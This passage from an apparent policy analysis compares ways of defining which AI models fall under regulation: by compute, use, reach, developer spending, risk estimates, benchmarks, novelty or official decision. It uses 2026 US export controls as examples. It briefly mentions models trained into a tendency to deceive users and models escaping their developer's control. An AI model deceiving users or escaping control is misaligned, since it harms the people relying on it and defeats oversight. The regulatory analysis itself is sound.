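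A good first filter should therefore have a low threshold and pass many harmless models on to the second stage. The EU comes closest to this. Its threshold is lower than those in the American laws, providers can contest the result, and the EU can designate models that the threshold misses. The state laws have no second stage that decides coverage. They require large developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk, but only if those models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

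Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover more models and add only a modest burden, because most of the duties concern publishing and reporting, and the revenue tiers would still spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. It would not cover a model distilled for less than $100. To find such models, a regulator would need to test abilities directly or monitor how people use and distribute models.

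## Definitions by use, reach, developer, risk or official decision

A model distilled for less than $100 falls below every compute threshold, but a bank can still use it to refuse loans and millions of people can take its advice. Some rules therefore classify models by what people use them for, how many people use them, who built them or how much harm they could do, rather than by how they were trained. Others let an official decide which models to cover.

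### What people use it for

Much of the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The annex names particular uses within each area, such as filtering job applications. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

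A listed use is not always enough to make a system high-risk. The test is roughly:

listed use AND (significant risk of harm OR profiling of individuals)

This test covers weak systems that capability lists miss. For example, a bank that relies on a scoring formula it trained on a laptop can wrongly refuse credit to thousands of people. The test also excludes a very capable model if people use it only to plan holidays.

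The duties for the listed uses do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the duties for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because it depends on the intended purpose that a system's provider states. The maker of a general chatbot may not intend it for hiring, but a manager can paste in 200 job applications and ask for a ranking. Under the Act, a business that puts a general system to a listed use can take on a provider's duties. The business would then have to document and manage the risks of a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

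Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules based on use can be more burdensome than rules for models because they apply to many more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and services. The bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The employer in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger company would have had the same problem.

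The EU's list of high-risk uses only partly avoids this problem. Asking a chatbot to draft a job description would probably count as harmless preparation, but the list includes placing targeted job advertisements.

A list of uses also requires lawmakers to predict what people will do with a technology that keeps gaining abilities. Some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive, its users will probably not notice, and may themselves be deceived. People who want to build a weapon will also not file an impact assessment. Use is a sensible basis for rules about loans and hiring, where the harm lies in a particular decision, but a poor one for rules about weapons or loss of control.

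### How many people it reaches

The AI Act also treats a model's reach as a possible source of systemic risk. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates models, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also lists the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold for it.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, that a test based on reach could cover harms that require neither advanced abilities nor bad intentions. A chatbot that gives politically slanted answers has little effect on any one person, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. The same is true of a chatbot that repeats stereotypes or gets climate science wrong. Röttger and colleagues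 consider these harms less severe than those of frontier capabilities but "almost certainly" happening already.

The Act is unclear about whether popularity alone is enough. Its recitals and its articles join the elements differently:

- Recital 111: high-impact capabilities OR significant impact through reach.
- Article 3(65): a risk specific to high-impact capabilities AND a significant impact, through reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society.

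A mediocre chatbot with 50 million users could pose a systemic risk under the recital but not under the article. Röttger and colleagues quote both passages and conclude that using reach is legally feasible. The article weakens that conclusion, since recitals only help to interpret a law. But Article 51 supports it by letting the Commission designate a model for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities.

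Röttger and colleagues would measure a model's reach by counting the people who interact with it directly. They exclude people who only read AI-written articles, because that would include every internet user. Providers would report each month how many people had sent a model more than a set number of requests, counting registered users where possible and IP addresses otherwise.

Users are harder to count when they reach a model through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, because one API customer may be a student or a company whose own app has two million users. Röttger and colleagues would make the company report its users too, and they expect the resulting double counting to be negligible. They reject download figures and surveys as substitutes because downloads don't show how many people use a model, and most people don't know which version they are using.

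They expect a suitable reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers. Reach would affect a model's classification only if the model had millions of users.

Counting users separately for each model creates a loophole. If the threshold were 10 million users, a company with 30 million could spread them evenly over six versions of its chatbot, and none would qualify. To prevent this, a regulator would have to combine the user counts of versions that behave alike. A threshold based on users also comes too late for dangers that exist before release, and it would not cover a model with few users, even if it helped five of them build a weapon.

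Even a correct classification might do little about a risk such as political bias, because the stricter duties are aimed at other dangers. The draft Code of Practice that Röttger and colleagues examined concentrates on risks from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model against theft, for example, does not reduce its political bias. Röttger and colleagues think the more general duties, such as assessing and reporting risks, could still help.

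### Who built it

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier of AI, as US law often regulates companies in banking and insurance. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

Some dangers do not come from the properties of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination. A law that regulates companies rather than individual models can deal with all of these cases.

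It also avoids difficult questions about how to define a new model and count its training compute. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a duty to report every "new model" needs a rule about which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Coverage also would not depend on whether training compute includes the operations used to generate synthetic data or to repeat a failed run.

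Capability thresholds can discourage testing if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law. A threshold based on the company's spending doesn't create this incentive, because test results don't change how much it spends.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for those companies, but think the leading ones would still need special rules.

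The spending trigger also depends on capability, because the sample text counts only spending aimed at models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and reason about as well as a typical human or better. A company that spent $2 billion on protein-design models could argue that none of it counted. The trigger is still easier to apply than a test of finished models, because plans and budgets exist before training.

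A $1 billion threshold would also leave out some very large models. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, a company with a $900 million research budget could spend half of it on a single training run of 4.5 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold in the state laws.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise, in which training one sufficiently large model would bring the whole company under the law. The state laws that combine a compute threshold with revenue tiers already partly do this. An article in Lawfare describes another design, in which a self-regulatory organisation would write binding rules for all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The article says the US executive branch is actively considering this design.

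### How much harm it could do

A law could also try to measure risk directly, with a threshold for the maximum likelihood of an accident of a given severity. For example, it might allow a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills 1,000. Both limits allow an average of 0.001 deaths a year. A society that especially fears disasters might make the second limit stricter.

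This approach would exempt a highly capable model that had been shown to be safe and cover a weak one that had not. But the numbers are hard to estimate. Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year try to make a weapon, and that a model raises each person's chance of success by between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Multiplying the low figures gives one extra success every 10,000 years, and multiplying the high figures gives one every year. If the limit is one every 1,000 years, the estimate is too wide to determine whether the model exceeds it.

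For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should not yet base decisions mainly on such estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mostly on the capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out roughly which abilities would exceed it, and test for those. It would still need to estimate risk, but only once and with time for argument, rather than under pressure before each release.

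California's SB 53 puts a number on severity but not on likelihood. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size and kind:

(more than 50 people killed or seriously injured OR more than $1 billion in property damage) AND a single incident AND (expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon OR a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight OR escape from the control of the developer or user)

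Training compute determines which models the law covers, while the definition determines which dangers large developers must address in their safety plans. Lawmakers chose the figures in the definition, and New York's original text used 100 people where California used 50.

The conditions exclude some large harms. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people in separate conversations, the harm would not count as a single incident. The cyberattack clause has a more serious gap, because it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. It would not apply if a criminal closely supervised the model throughout an attack that did $2 billion of damage. The earlier "knowledge and autonomy" rule also fails to cover harm done with a willing human's help.

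"Foreseeable and material" gives no probability, so two developers could agree that the chance of a disaster is one in 100,000 but disagree about whether their plans must address it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies instead set common hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards. That would stop companies from grading themselves, but the agencies would still have to decide what puts a model in each level.

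### Testing ability and harmful behaviour together

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, suggests that the EU combine capability tests with safety benchmarks, which check whether a model behaves harmfully. The reason for this "dual trigger" is that a highly capable model is not always high-risk, and a model well behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack.

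Because safety benchmarks are expensive, Vanschoren proposes testing in two stages. The first would run cheap capability tests on all general-purpose models, along with a quick check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. The second would run detailed safety tests on models that did well on the capability tests and on any meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis.

Like a compute filter, the first stage could miss a model with modest general ability but extensive knowledge of pathogens. That model would never take a biological test unless its developer meant it for a high-risk field. Adding a short test for each major danger to the first stage would fix this, though it would take extra work.

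How the two triggers should combine is also unclear. Vanschoren recommends classifying models on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, which seems to mean that a model must meet both triggers. But the argument about models behind the frontier works only if either trigger is enough on its own.

The benchmarks are immature. One collection, AI Luminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard and measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an earlier stage. Language models wrote many of the existing test questions, which can make the questions unreliable.

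Refusal is a doubtful basis for classification because a developer can train a model to refuse and someone who downloads it can train it to stop. The EU does not let a provider avoid its upper tier by citing safeguards, and a benchmark that rewarded refusals would partly undo that rule. Safety benchmarks would be more useful for checking whether a covered model is fit for release.

### Whether anyone understands it yet

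People worry about frontier models partly because nobody knows what a new one can do. A law could therefore treat a model as frontier until regulators understand what it can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* finds a precedent in the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires permission to manufacture any "new" chemical. A chemical is new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States.

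The category would update without anyone revising its definition, and it would include a model with a surprising design even if its training used little compute. A definition based on a fixed number of operations or a list of known dangers can't do this.

But a chemical has a fixed identity, while a model changes whenever someone trains it further. Regulators would have to handle a great many trivial cases if the law treated every altered copy as new. If copies kept the original's status, a developer could make a familiar model dangerous without losing its exemption. The law would need a measure of how different a model must be to count as new, and *Legal Considerations* predicts that regulators would have to use a proxy or a formal process for classifying models instead.

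Familiar things can still be dangerous, as some chemicals on the list of known chemicals are. A model would no longer be new once regulators had studied it thoroughly, even if they found that it could design pathogens. Novelty therefore works best as a reason to examine a model, with other rules to address what the examination finds.

### When an official decides

An official can also name the models that a rule covers. In the EU, the Commission can place a general-purpose model in the upper tier on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the text of the Act reproduced by Prighter. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and reach.

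A provider that disagrees with the Commission's decision can ask it to reassess the model, but only after six months and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The outcome is hard to predict because the criteria have no fixed weights, but both sides know which criteria apply.

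American officials have more discretion, and companies know less about how they will use it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding what counts as a "covered frontier model", based on a classified process for testing cyber abilities. Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

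The order describes this framework as voluntary and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The framework also concerns only one kind of danger, so a model that could design a pathogen but not break into a computer would not qualify. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models today, but the order contains no such test.

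A secret threshold is hard to game, but it is also hard to plan for, and outside researchers cannot check whether it is set at a sensible level.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models without using the new category. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

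A company cannot easily check the nationality of every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, and access was due to return the next day.

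On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the threat of export controls has made the voluntary framework a licensing system in practice.

Critics mainly object that nobody outside the process knows the criteria. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, lists which models the framework covers among the things still unknown. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also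 refers to "unspecified criteria".

Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's campaign early access to a new model, or holds back a company's release to help a competitor. It does not claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

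Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the administration by telling a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the law, but the next developer still can't predict how officials will decide.

In an emergency, officials who decide case by case can act within days on a danger that no legislature foresaw. But when the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined and cleared a model or overlooked it.

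### How far a US agency can fill in a definition

Congress could put a broad definition in a statute and let an agency supply the details, but this has been riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if the judges preferred another reading. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave rules for AI as an example of a question that courts would now control.

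If a statute tells an agency to define "frontier model", the agency can still do so. Relying on a power that Congress only implied is riskier. In the dispute over small electric motors, the Department of Energy had express authority to set efficiency standards but not to define "small electric motor".

*Legal Considerations* discusses a hypothetical federal law with the performance test from the May 2024 draft of SB 1047. Under that law, an agency might announce each year how much compute was now enough to match the 2024 standard. If the law didn't expressly authorize the announcement, a developer could challenge it in court. Even if the law expressly allowed the agency to update the compute figure, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure if compute stopped being useful.

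Giving the agency very broad authority creates other problems. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency at least an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is now easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test that would let agencies fill in only the details. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and deciding which AI models companies may sell could well be one.

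Updates are also slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and then wait at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect. The process takes several months to several years. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on AI chips.

These limits help explain the appeal of export controls, because the 2018 statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. An ordinary licensing system would not have this exemption. Just Security predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system for AI models that lacked plausible support in a statute.

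The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency this kind of express instruction. It would be safest if Congress also named the dangers and let the agency choose the measures and numerical thresholds.

### The alternatives compared

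The table treats each alternative as a way to decide which systems a rule covers.

| Basis | How easy to measure | When it can apply | Likely to miss | Likely to cover wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Fairly easy for narrow systems, hard for general ones | Once someone plans a use | Dangers from training, secret misuse, unforeseen uses | Minor steps in a listed activity |
| Reach | Easy for providers, hard for outsiders | After release | Dangerous models with few users | Popular models that do little harm |
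| Developer | Easy from accounts, apart from deciding which research counts | Before training | Small or efficient developers | Harmless projects at large companies |
| Risk | Very hard | Before release in principle, but with poor estimates | Dangers nobody has thought of | Models with exaggerated estimates |
| Capability and safety tests | Moderate for capability, hard for harmful behaviour | After at least some training | Specialised models that fail the first screen | Capable models that give bad answers but pose little danger |
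| Novelty | Hard without a proxy | Before release, or earlier if the design is known | Familiar but dangerous models | Harmless models with unusual designs |
| Official decision | Depends on the criteria and whether they are public | At any time, including after release | Models that officials overlook or favour | Models that officials misjudge or dislike |
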